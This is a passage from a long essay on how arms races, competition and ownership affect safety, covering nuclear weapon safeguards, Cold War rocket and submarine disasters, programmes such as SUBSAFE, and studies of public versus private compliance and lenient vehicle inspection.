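Commanders want a nuclear weapon to explode every time they order it to and never to explode otherwise. The two demands conflict, since each lock or switch is another part that might fail in a war. The Navy learned this from an early warhead for its Polaris missile. For safety, designers had put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, and a motor was supposed to pull it out before use. The wires corroded and snapped, and by the mid-1960s engineers suspected that most of the warheads wouldn't work.

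The wire was there because the design was not "one-point safe". To produce a nuclear explosion, the conventional explosives around a core must go off at many points at almost exactly the same moment. In a crash or a fire, they are more likely to go off at a single point. Under the standard that the United States adopted in 1968, a detonation at one point must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, conventional explosives detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, as the bombs' designers intended.

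One-point safety is no help if an accident sends the normal firing signal to the detonators. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Sandia engineers burned and crushed components to see what would happen. They found, for example, that a charred circuit board could conduct electricity along paths that nobody had designed. They answered with a combination of parts:

- A barrier encloses the firing circuit and keeps out stray electricity.
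- "Strong links" are switches in the barrier that close only after a complicated signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- "Weak links" are essential components that fail early in a fire or crash, so that the weapon stops working before the strong links can give way.

In 1974 Bob Peurifoy, who had recently taken charge of weapon development at Sandia, persuaded the laboratory to warn the government in writing that many bombs on aircraft did not meet modern safety standards. He wanted to modify or retire them. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), military officials preferred to spend the money on new weapons, questioned whether the danger was real, and asked for more studies. The first bomb with the new safety system entered service in 1977, but older ones remained on bombers kept ready to take off.

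In September 1980 one of those bombers caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with nuclear weapons on board. It burned for about three hours, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The Air Force kept a short-range missile, one of the weapons that worried Peurifoy most, on alert aircraft until June 1990, after the heads of the weapons laboratories had told Congress about the problem. The fix lag was almost sixteen years from the written warning. That December, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell largely confirmed Sandia's concerns.

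The race made this delay worse, since the money for safety would have come out of the budget for new weapons to match the Soviet Union. Bureaucratic habit also contributed, because officials who had certified a bomb as safe did not want to hear that it wasn't. The remedy also arrived just as the Cold War was ending, when taking a weapon off alert had become much easier.

### Sagan's argument and the missing explosion

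In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories about accidents, using American nuclear weapons as his case study. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders make safety a priority, duplicate important parts, train people well and learn from mistakes. In Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct an error.

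Sagan expected the nuclear forces to be a strong case for high reliability, because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Instead, he found a long series of close calls, many of which officials had concealed or misreported. He argues that organisations have goals besides safety, and that units hide errors to avoid blame, so leaders learn the wrong lessons or none.

Backup systems could even create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed near Thule was often assigned to circle above the base and report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the base's early-warning radar, so that headquarters would not mistake a radar failure for an attack. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once. That would have looked exactly like an attack, and been a far more convincing false alarm than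 a radar failure alone.

Critics reply that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident in any country. The Defense Department acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none led to a nuclear explosion. These critics see Sagan's close calls as cases in which the safeguards worked. At Goldsboro, for example, the switch that prevented a nuclear explosion was a safety device.

The record is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the weapons met their own standard of one in a million. If each serious accident had an 8 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of having 32 accidents without one would still be about 7 percent. According to Schlosser, a 1970 Sandia study counted at least 1,200 weapons in "significant" incidents between 1950 and 1968, many of them minor. Even if all 1,200 had been equally dangerous, the lack of an explosion would show, with 95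 percent confidence, only that the chance per weapon was below about 1 in 400. The standard is 2,500 times stricter. Engineers have to assess risks that small by analysing the design, which is what Peurifoy and his colleagues were doing when officials asked them for more proof.

Sagan's theory applies even without a race, since a monopolist could run a complicated system just as badly. But racing worsens the conditions that worry Perrow. Weapons that must be ready to launch within minutes leave people very little time to notice a mistake.

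### Secrecy, self-regulation and indemnity

Governments have good security reasons to hide bomb designs, but Goodman found that the main reason for keeping some of the intentional radioactive releases secret was to avoid public alarm, with no sign of a national security motive. People who don't know they have breathed radioactive iodine can't see a doctor about it, complain to a politician or sue. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by congressional auditors, describes several planned releases at American sites besides the Green Run.

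The AEC also supervised itself, since it had to produce weapons quickly while deciding how much radiation was acceptable for the workers and neighbours of its own plants. Congress broke it up in 1974, but the agencies that inherited the weapons factories, ending with the Department of Energy, continued to regulate safety at their own sites. In 1984 a federal court ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to a weapons plant in Tennessee. Congress created an independent safety board for such sites in 1988, more than forty years after Hanford opened, but the board can only make recommendations.

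Private companies ran most of the factories, and the government protected them from liability. DuPont built Hanford for a one-dollar fee on condition that the government would cover its losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made this protection, called indemnity, permanent and covered contractors even if they had been grossly negligent. Few companies would have accepted the work without it, since insurers could not price the risk. But it also removed much of the financial pressure that liability puts on a carmaker or a drug company. Neighbours of Rocky Flats, a plutonium factory near Denver, sued its two former operators in 1990. The case was settled in 2016 for $375 million, which taxpayers paid.

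The people near Hanford had a similar wait. They began to sue in 1990, after the government released thousands of pages of records. The first trial did not take place until 2005, when two of six plaintiffs won a total of about $545,000, and the last cases settled in 2015. People downwind of the Nevada tests had to sue the government itself. A federal judge found it negligent in 1984. In 1987 an appeals court, without finding that the tests had been safe, threw out the decision because the law protects officials' policy choices from such claims.

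### Compensation

Congress eventually paid some of these people without making them go to court. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990 covers people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests, took part in atmospheric tests or worked in uranium mining. They need to show only that they have a listed disease and were in a listed place for long enough. They don't have to prove that radiation caused the disease, which would be almost impossible for any one patient with a common cancer.

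The law lapsed in 2024. Congress revived and expanded it on July 4, 2025, in a tax and spending bill that passed the Senate 51 to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). The new version covers all of Utah and Idaho, as well as people in New Mexico who may have breathed fallout from the first test in 1945. It raises the payment for people downwind from $50,000 to $100,000 and moves the eligibility cutoff for uranium workers from 1971 to 1990. It also pays up to $50,000, or more if medical bills were higher, to people who became ill after living near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

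The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the revived law. It had approved over 14,000 of more than 67,000 claims, an average of about $70,000 per approved claim.

| People harmed | First exposure | First payment or law that covered them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 1954 | 1955 | Under 1 year |
| Rongelap islanders | 1954 | 1964 | 10 years |
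| People downwind of the Nevada tests | 1951 | 1990 | 39 years |
| American troops who cleaned up Palomares | 1966 | 2022 | 56 years |
| People in New Mexico downwind of the first test | 1945 | 2025 | 80 years |

The Japanese government backed the crew, and the United States paid Japan $2 million in a settlement within ten months. The islanders, who lived in a US-administered territory, had far less influence. A tribunal later awarded the people of the Marshall Islands more than $2 billion, but its fund ran out after paying a small part of this.

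RECA still leaves out many people. The Justice Department's list of areas for claims about fallout and waste includes no part of Washington state, so people who breathed Hanford's iodine do not qualify. The office of Rep. Moylan, who represents Guam, supports a 2026 bill to cover more of the excluded communities.

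## Rockets and submarines: disasters and reforms in state programmes

Rockets and submarines mainly endangered the people who built, commanded and crewed them, whereas nuclear weapons factories mostly harmed workers and neighbours who had little influence over how the factories operated. A government that neglected rocket or submarine safety could therefore lose its own experts and equipment. This risk did not prevent some terrible accidents, but it helps explain why the US Navy responded to one of them by creating an unusually strict safety system.

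### The Nedelin explosion, 1960

The R-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile that was expected to take much less time to prepare for launch than earlier ones. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, hoped to test it in time for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and eyewitness accounts. In September 1960, Yangel sent the first missile to the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, with many technical problems unsolved.

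The launch team fuelled the missile on October 23. Its propellants were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other. Everyone who wasn't needed should have left by then, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed, and the safety officers did not feel able to enforce the rules against their own commander. The missile began to leak. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of seals, so the missile could stay fuelled for at most two days.

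Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad. There was no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellants would have ruined it for another attempt. His superiors refused. According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that nobody would get such a chance in a nuclear war.

The next evening, about 250 people were still near the missile, including Nedelin, who sat on a chair less than 20 metres from it. After an earlier test, someone had left a switch in the wrong position, and the crew reset it half an hour before the planned launch. Because the missile's batteries were already on, resetting the switch started the second-stage engine, whose flame burned through the fuel tank below. The explosion and its aftermath killed at least 92 people, including Nedelin. Yangel survived because he had gone for a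 cigarette break.

Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, headed the commission that investigated the explosion. It blamed the control system's design and managers who had been too confident in the missile, and found that the crew could have prevented the fire by resetting the switch before turning on the power. The commission punished nobody and recommended that tests resume in November. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised other victims' relatives to tell the same story. Officials also refused at first to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients. The Soviet press did not report the explosion until 1989.

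If Nedelin did make the remark about nuclear war, it is nearly conclusive evidence that military rivalry weakened safety, because he was using the needs of a future war to reject a precaution. But the deadline came from a national holiday and a leader who wanted good news, and had little to do with what the Americans were about to do.

### Apollo 1, January 1967

NASA, a civilian agency, ran Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon. Apollo was still part of a race between governments, because President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970 largely to outdo the Soviet Union.

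On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside a sealed capsule in Florida. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which makes ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably in the wiring, and spread within seconds. The hatch opened inward, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, and all three men died.

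NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* reports that the test conditions were "extremely hazardous" but that neither the agency nor its contractor had recognised this. The test had seemed safe because the rocket beneath the crew contained no fuel. As a result, the launch centre had not applied its usual procedures for dangerous tests, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities.

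People had warned NASA about both the capsule and the oxygen. In late 1965 the programme's director, General Samuel Phillips, severely criticised the work of North American Aviation, which was building the capsule. In September 1966 an executive at General Electric, Hilliard Paige, wrote to NASA about the danger of fire and cautioned against relying on the success of earlier flights with pure oxygen. The Soviet Union had also lost a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, to a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, but kept his death secret for 25 years. The secrecy probably made little difference to Apollo, since American researchers had already had oxygen fires.

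The hazard was therefore easy to discover, but the evidence that the race caused the neglect is fairly weak. NASA was in a hurry, with the crew's launch planned for February 21. But it had chosen pure oxygen because the equipment was lighter and simpler, and had used it on every previous crewed flight without a fire, so habit may explain the decision just as well as haste.

Most members of the board that investigated the fire worked for NASA, and *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, recounts that many reporters expected a cover-up. The board nevertheless submitted a highly critical report within ten weeks. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and replaced the pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. NASA flew no astronauts for more than twenty months, but Apollo still reached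 the Moon first.

The organisational reforms were less successful. Congress created an independent advisory panel and ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the programmes those offices were supposed to oversee also funded them, and NASA had still not fixed this when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts.

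### Soyuz 1, April 1967

In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo 1 crew and that his own country was in no such hurry. About six weeks later, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in a spacecraft that had never completed a successful test flight.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes three attempts to fly the new Soyuz without a crew. Ground controllers lost the first during its return, the second destroyed its launch pad, and the third came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Another automated flight was the obvious next step, but Soviet leaders wanted a success around May Day. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten Gemini missions. Smithsonian Magazine adds that a crewed flight would coincide with a summit at which Brezhnev could boast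 about it.

Most of the engineers consulted recommended flying with a crew. At least three senior people objected at various stages but were outvoted. Vasily Mishin, whose bureau designed Soyuz, complained in 1990 that officials had constantly hurried his staff. He also insisted that no supervisor would have approved the flight unless he was certain that his own system worked.

Komarov's spacecraft was meant to dock with a second one, which would launch a day later with three cosmonauts aboard. After a solar panel failed to open and a navigation sensor fogged up, officials cancelled the second launch and ordered Komarov home. His main parachute jammed in its container, the backup tangled with a smaller parachute, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour. According to the CIA's *Death of Soviet Cosmonaut Komarov* (1967), the Soviet government announced his death and the parachute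 failure the same day. It had already announced the launch, so it could hardly have blamed a plane crash this time.

Investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute container. According to a rival account that circulated among engineers, factory staff had baked the capsule without covering the container, which left the container's inner walls rough and sticky. Either fault would probably have killed the other three cosmonauts as well. According to The Space Review, none of the people who opposed the launch had worried about the parachute. Four drop tests had also failed to expose the problem. But the opponents' caution did not depend on guessing which part would fail, because an automated flight would probably have ended in the same crash with nobody on board.

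Soyuz 1 is stronger evidence against racing than Apollo 1. Officials knew the spacecraft was unreliable and had a workable precaution available. They skipped it when they were falling behind a real rival. The holiday deadline and a management culture that discouraged dissent also contributed.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

USS *Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. It sank during a test dive in the Atlantic on April 10, 1963, killing all 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians on board.

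The exact cause is uncertain, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. At least one pipe joint probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to rise by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

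The Navy already had reason to distrust the joints. About 3,000 of them had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During the *Thresher*'s last maintenance period, a shipyard tested 145 with ultrasound, a new technique at the time, and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 would have been substandard in total. The yard was allowed to test only as many as it could without delaying the submarine, and the Navy then sent it to sea.

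That condition is direct evidence that the schedule took priority over a precaution. It doesn't prove that competition with the Soviet Union was the reason, because shipyards have schedules anyway. The official inquiry also found poor specifications, poor workmanship and missing records. It concluded that the Navy's management of risk had not kept up with its submarines' capabilities, according to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011).

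### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. Within eight weeks it had created a programme called SUBSAFE, and it issued detailed requirements that December.

SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the crew can reach the surface if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors. Leveson thinks this narrow focus makes the extra work more acceptable. Certification covers the design, materials, construction and testing of every part that matters for this purpose, and it proceeds in steps:

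1. The Navy writes the requirements into its contracts with designers, shipyards and suppliers.
2. Workers record what they did, with measurements or test results that someone else can verify, and sign their names. A perfect weld without this evidence does not qualify, and neither does an estimate that a failure is improbable.
3. Auditors check a sample of the parts and records.
4. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, who decides whether the submarine can begin sea trials.
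5. After the trials, another review decides whether it can operate without restrictions.
6. Anyone who later works on a certified system must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at set intervals.

Three separate organisations take part in certification. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work and checks compliance. Representatives of all three attend the presentation in the fourth step, and any of them can stop the process until their concern is resolved.

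This arrangement protects safety from schedule pressure because a manager who is running late cannot relax the rules and can choose only among designs that the technical authority has already approved. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, SUBSAFE is also relatively immune to budget pressure, whereas a shuttle manager at NASA had to balance cost, schedule and safety.

The system still deteriorated for a time. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy made the safety office independent in September 1985, more than twenty years after the *Thresher* sank, and soon began to audit its own headquarters as well as individual submarines. Sullivan told Congress that staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing at their annual training.

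### Losses before and after, and the *Scorpion*

The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has since lost only USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the loss rate had already fallen before 1963. Leveson lists only three losses between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, or about one every six years. One was the *Thresher*. The others followed a battery explosion and a collision, which stricter rules for pipes might not have prevented. A crash in 2005 provides more specific evidence. USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one sailor and wrecking the bow, but the pressure hull held, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned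 to port under its own power.

The *Scorpion* was due for a major overhaul in 1967. Cold War demands had left the Navy short of submarines, so it shortened the work, postponed the SUBSAFE inspections, and did not install the new emergency systems. SUBSAFE's higher standards had added to the pressure by making approved parts scarce. The Navy clearly neglected the submarine's safety, partly because of the race, but this neglect may not have caused the sinking. Leveson considers it most likely that one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploded, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

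### Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy's first well-known nuclear accident happened in July 1961 aboard the *K-19*, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The navy had hurried the submarine into service to match American missile submarines. The builders had not installed a backup cooling system, so when a reactor lost its coolant in the North Atlantic, crew members improvised one in an intensely radioactive compartment without proper protective clothing. They prevented a worse accident, but eight of them died within weeks. The government kept the accident secret for almost thirty years.

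| Submarine | Year | Accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K-19* | 1961 | Reactor lost its coolant | 8 within weeks |
| *K-27* | 1968 | Reactor failed | 9 |
| *K-8* | 1970 | Fire, then sank | 52 |
| *K-429* | 1983 | Flooded during a dive and sank | 16 |
| *K-431* | 1985 | Reactor exploded during refuelling | 10 |
| *K-219* | 1986 | Explosion in a missile tube, then sank | At least 4 |
| *Komsomolets* | 1989 | Fire, then sank | 42 |

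Judged by sinkings alone, the Soviet record does not look much worse than the American one. About 114 people died in the table's four sinkings of Soviet nuclear submarines, half as many as died on the *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, and the Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States. The difference is clearer in reactor accidents, since no American naval reactor has had a fatal one, and in losses after 1968. The US Navy has not lost a submarine since then, while all four Soviet sinkings came later, and the Russian navy lost the *Kursk* and its crew of 118 in 2000.

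The *K-429* shows what can happen when nobody has the right to refuse. Its captain, Nikolai Suvorov, said he had objected that the submarine was not ready and many of the men were not from its regular crew. His superiors ordered him to sail anyway. The submarine dived with its ventilation system open to the sea, and a court later sent Suvorov to prison.

### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US naval reactor programme in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He held positions in both the Navy and the civilian agency responsible for nuclear energy, and he personally interviewed the officers who would operate his reactors. *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* (Bowman, 2003) explains that President Reagan preserved these powers in an executive order when Rickover retired. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and is responsible for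 every stage of a reactor's life, from research to disposal, so nobody can pass a design fault on to another department.

At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate office. This is almost the opposite of SUBSAFE's division of powers, but in both programmes someone whose main concern is meeting a deadline cannot waive a safety requirement.

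By December 2024 the programme had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), and it has never had a reactor accident. This record is impressive but, like the absence of accidental nuclear explosions, it can't show exactly how small the risk is. A fleet that averaged one accident every 5,000 reactor-years would still have about a 22 percent chance of reaching 7,600 without one.

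People sometimes cite this record to argue that military programmes can be safer than civilian ones, and they are right that this is possible. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's safety system weaker than those of both Navy programmes. It also found that unmanned Air Force launches failed 2.9 percent of the time when the non-profit Aerospace Corporation had independently checked them, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and their payloads were not identical, however, so independent checks may not explain the whole gap. Such checks can also fail. In 1999 an Air Force rocket left an $800 million satellite in a useless orbit because someone had misplaced a decimal point and several layers of review had missed the error.

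Military control isn't what makes a reactor safe. The Soviet navy was a military organisation too, and the US Army, whose reactors Rickover did not control, had an accident at its SL-1 reactor in Idaho in January 1961 that killed all three operators. Civilian industries can also become very safe, and the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that commercial aviation has done so. Private contractors do most of the work on American nuclear submarines, and they meet SUBSAFE's requirements because their customer won't accept a submarine that doesn't meet them.

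The pressure of war might weaken even a good safety system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises researchers who praised the safety of aircraft carriers after watching them in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. In combat, safety competes with the mission. The *Scorpion*'s shortened overhaul suggests that this can also happen in a cold war.

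### Why navies fix faults, and why sailors can't sue

A navy that loses a submarine loses an expensive weapon, a crew that took years to train, and perhaps some secrets. A reactor accident could also lead other countries to close their ports to its nuclear ships, and American nuclear warships visit more than 150 foreign ports. In terms of Gan's model, the navy bears much of the hazard itself. Some decision-makers bear it too, because designers and senior managers routinely go on sea trials. A weapons factory that contaminates a river has much weaker reasons to change, because the harm falls mostly on people downstream.

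But bearing the risk does not always make people careful, as Nedelin showed by sitting next to his missile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only if they recognise the danger, and a commander who is sure that nothing will go wrong may risk his own life as readily as other people's.

American service members can't add to this pressure by suing. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court considered three claims against the government. In one, a soldier's widow blamed an unsafe heating system for the barracks fire that killed him. In another, an Army surgeon had left a towel two and a half feet long in a man's abdomen. The Court held that the law allowing people to sue the government for negligence does not cover injuries that arise from military service. It reasoned that service members already receive standard benefits and that Congress had not clearly meant to change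 their special relationship with the government. Later decisions added that lawsuits could undermine discipline.

Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned, and his father sued over the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that only it knew about.

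Congress has made a few exceptions. Since 2019, service members have been able to file claims with the Defense Department for malpractice in military hospitals, though they still can't take these claims to court. In 2022 it let people sue the government over contaminated water they had drunk at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, even if they had been there as Marines.

The *Feres* doctrine affects disclosure as well as compensation. Lawsuits made Ford's crash tests and Meta's research public, but sailors' families had no comparable way to get the Navy's records on the *Thresher*. A retired submarine captain, James Bryant, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Navy began releasing the inquiry's files in 2020, 57 years after the sinking.

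## Studies where the technology is the same but the owner or the competition differs

Accident records for submarines and painkillers can't show whether navies or drug companies take more care, because the two technologies differ in so many ways. Several studies give better evidence by comparing organisations that use the same technology but have different owners, numbers of rivals or amounts of money. Their results depend heavily on whether customers wanted safety and could see it, and on whether a regulator could punish an operator that neglected it.

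### Public and private owners under the same rules

In the United States, cities and other public bodies own power plants, hospitals and water utilities, as do private companies, and the same environmental laws apply to both. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used federal records to compare how often public and private owners broke two of these laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for factors including state, year, earlier violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

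| Violation | Public owners compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a given year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely |
| Breach of health standards for drinking water | 14% more breaches |
| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29% more failures |

The differences are modest in absolute terms. About 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority breach in a typical year, so public ownership would raise the risk to about 6 percent. A public water utility would breach a health standard about one extra time every 50 years. The testing failures are probably the best measure of management, because a utility may exceed a contaminant limit when its river is dirty, but whether it takes the required samples is largely within its control.

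In these cases, safety depended mainly on the regulator because customers could do little to improve it. Electricity customers have no strong reason to care about smoke that drifts over somebody else's town. Households want clean water, but they can't see most contaminants and can rarely switch suppliers.

### Why one government struggles to punish another

Konisky and Teodoro argue that public agencies find it harder than private firms to obey a rule and have less to lose by breaking it. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise water rates. If the public utility breaks the rule, a fine takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect. The regulator also can't realistically close a city's only water supply, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly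 shut down the US Navy for polluting.

Public agencies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. After losing in court, it persuaded Congress to exempt the dam.

The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20 percent less likely to be fined than private ones. Public owners also faced slightly fewer other sanctions under both laws, but these differences were not statistically significant.

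The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned owners at random. A public hospital may serve poorer patients in an older building, and county statistics can only partly account for these differences. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. They suggest the facilities in this larger group were too varied to compare.

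An earlier study of water systems, published by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec in 2008, concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its results contain several differences, which broadly match their own findings. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, add that forces outside managers' control affect violations at public sewage plants, and that motives other than money may lead managers to respond more strongly to enforcement.

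Konisky and Teodoro's results are also better evidence about local governments than about defence ministries, since local governments owned most of the public facilities and the federal government owned just 64 of the power plants and hospitals. But their explanation fits the American nuclear weapons factories quite well, because taxpayers covered the contractors' legal costs and the agency that ran the factories also regulated them. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) suggests remedies besides privatisation, such as giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help.

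### Nuclear plants before and after a sale

Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, so they may have had little to lose from an outage. These companies earned nothing from a reactor that wasn't running. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

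*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that influenced all reactors equally, such as a new national rule. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. These reactors also produced much more electricity after the sales, so the owners did not make them safer by running them less.

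Hausman's explanation is that safety and profit were mostly aligned. A malfunction could stop a reactor for weeks, which lost its owner a lot of money. Customers didn't contribute to this incentive, because people who buy electricity can't tell which plant it came from.

The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results do not show that competition made the reactors less safe.

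In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) warns that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophe. A company that loses money whenever a pump fails has a good reason to maintain its pumps, but much less reason to prevent a meltdown, because the damage to the public would far exceed the company's worth and the law limits its liability. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and might not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner could skip repairs without losing future profits.

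*Uranium Triangle* (2022) also supports the emphasis on regulators. It finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. The longer reviews may have uncovered problems, but the plants that received them may also have differed in other ways.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition is more harmful when customers prefer the unsafe product. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fixed price, and drivers can choose any garage. Most drivers want to pass, while other people breathe most of the pollution from a car that should have failed. A garage that fails a car risks losing the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a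 garage that had failed them.

Bennett and colleagues analysed about 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. For each extra rival nearby, a garage passed about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

This is a small effect, and garages in crowded areas may differ from others for reasons that have nothing to do with competition. Three further results make cheating a more convincing explanation:

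- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Nearby rivals raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect for newer ones. Mechanics can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer before the test, and the rules made this easier with older cars.
- Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Many new garages failed within two years, so they badly needed customers.

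Bennett and colleagues caution that their results don't definitively prove cause and effect. New York did punish cheating, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109 in 2010. But an inspector usually has to be present to catch a garage clearing a car's computer.

In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each area. They followed the same vehicles at the same stations before and after the government added competitors in 13 local markets. The share of older vehicles that passed their emissions test rose from about 90 to 95 percent, so the failure rate halved. Pass rates began to rise about six months before a new company opened, apparently because existing companies wanted a reputation for leniency.

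The first competitor had the largest effect, and later ones added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had many rivals within driving distance. When Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which has many inspection stations, they also found almost no effect. They recommend giving each area a single inspection company, chosen by competitive bidding. Officials in Chile already made unannounced visits to stations every week and could cancel a company's contract, but stations were still lenient.

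The Chilean study has weaknesses too. It relies on only 13 markets. The government usually added competitors in those markets because the number of vehicles was growing. The estimated effect is also smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's trend over time.

Barahona and colleagues found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent after a competitor arrived, but they found no increase in road accidents, even though stations also became more lenient about brakes and steering. Drivers may repair bad brakes even if the car passes inspection, because their own lives depend on them, but they have no such reason to repair a dirty exhaust.

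Carmakers may respond similarly to competition. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

### Scientists who race to publish first

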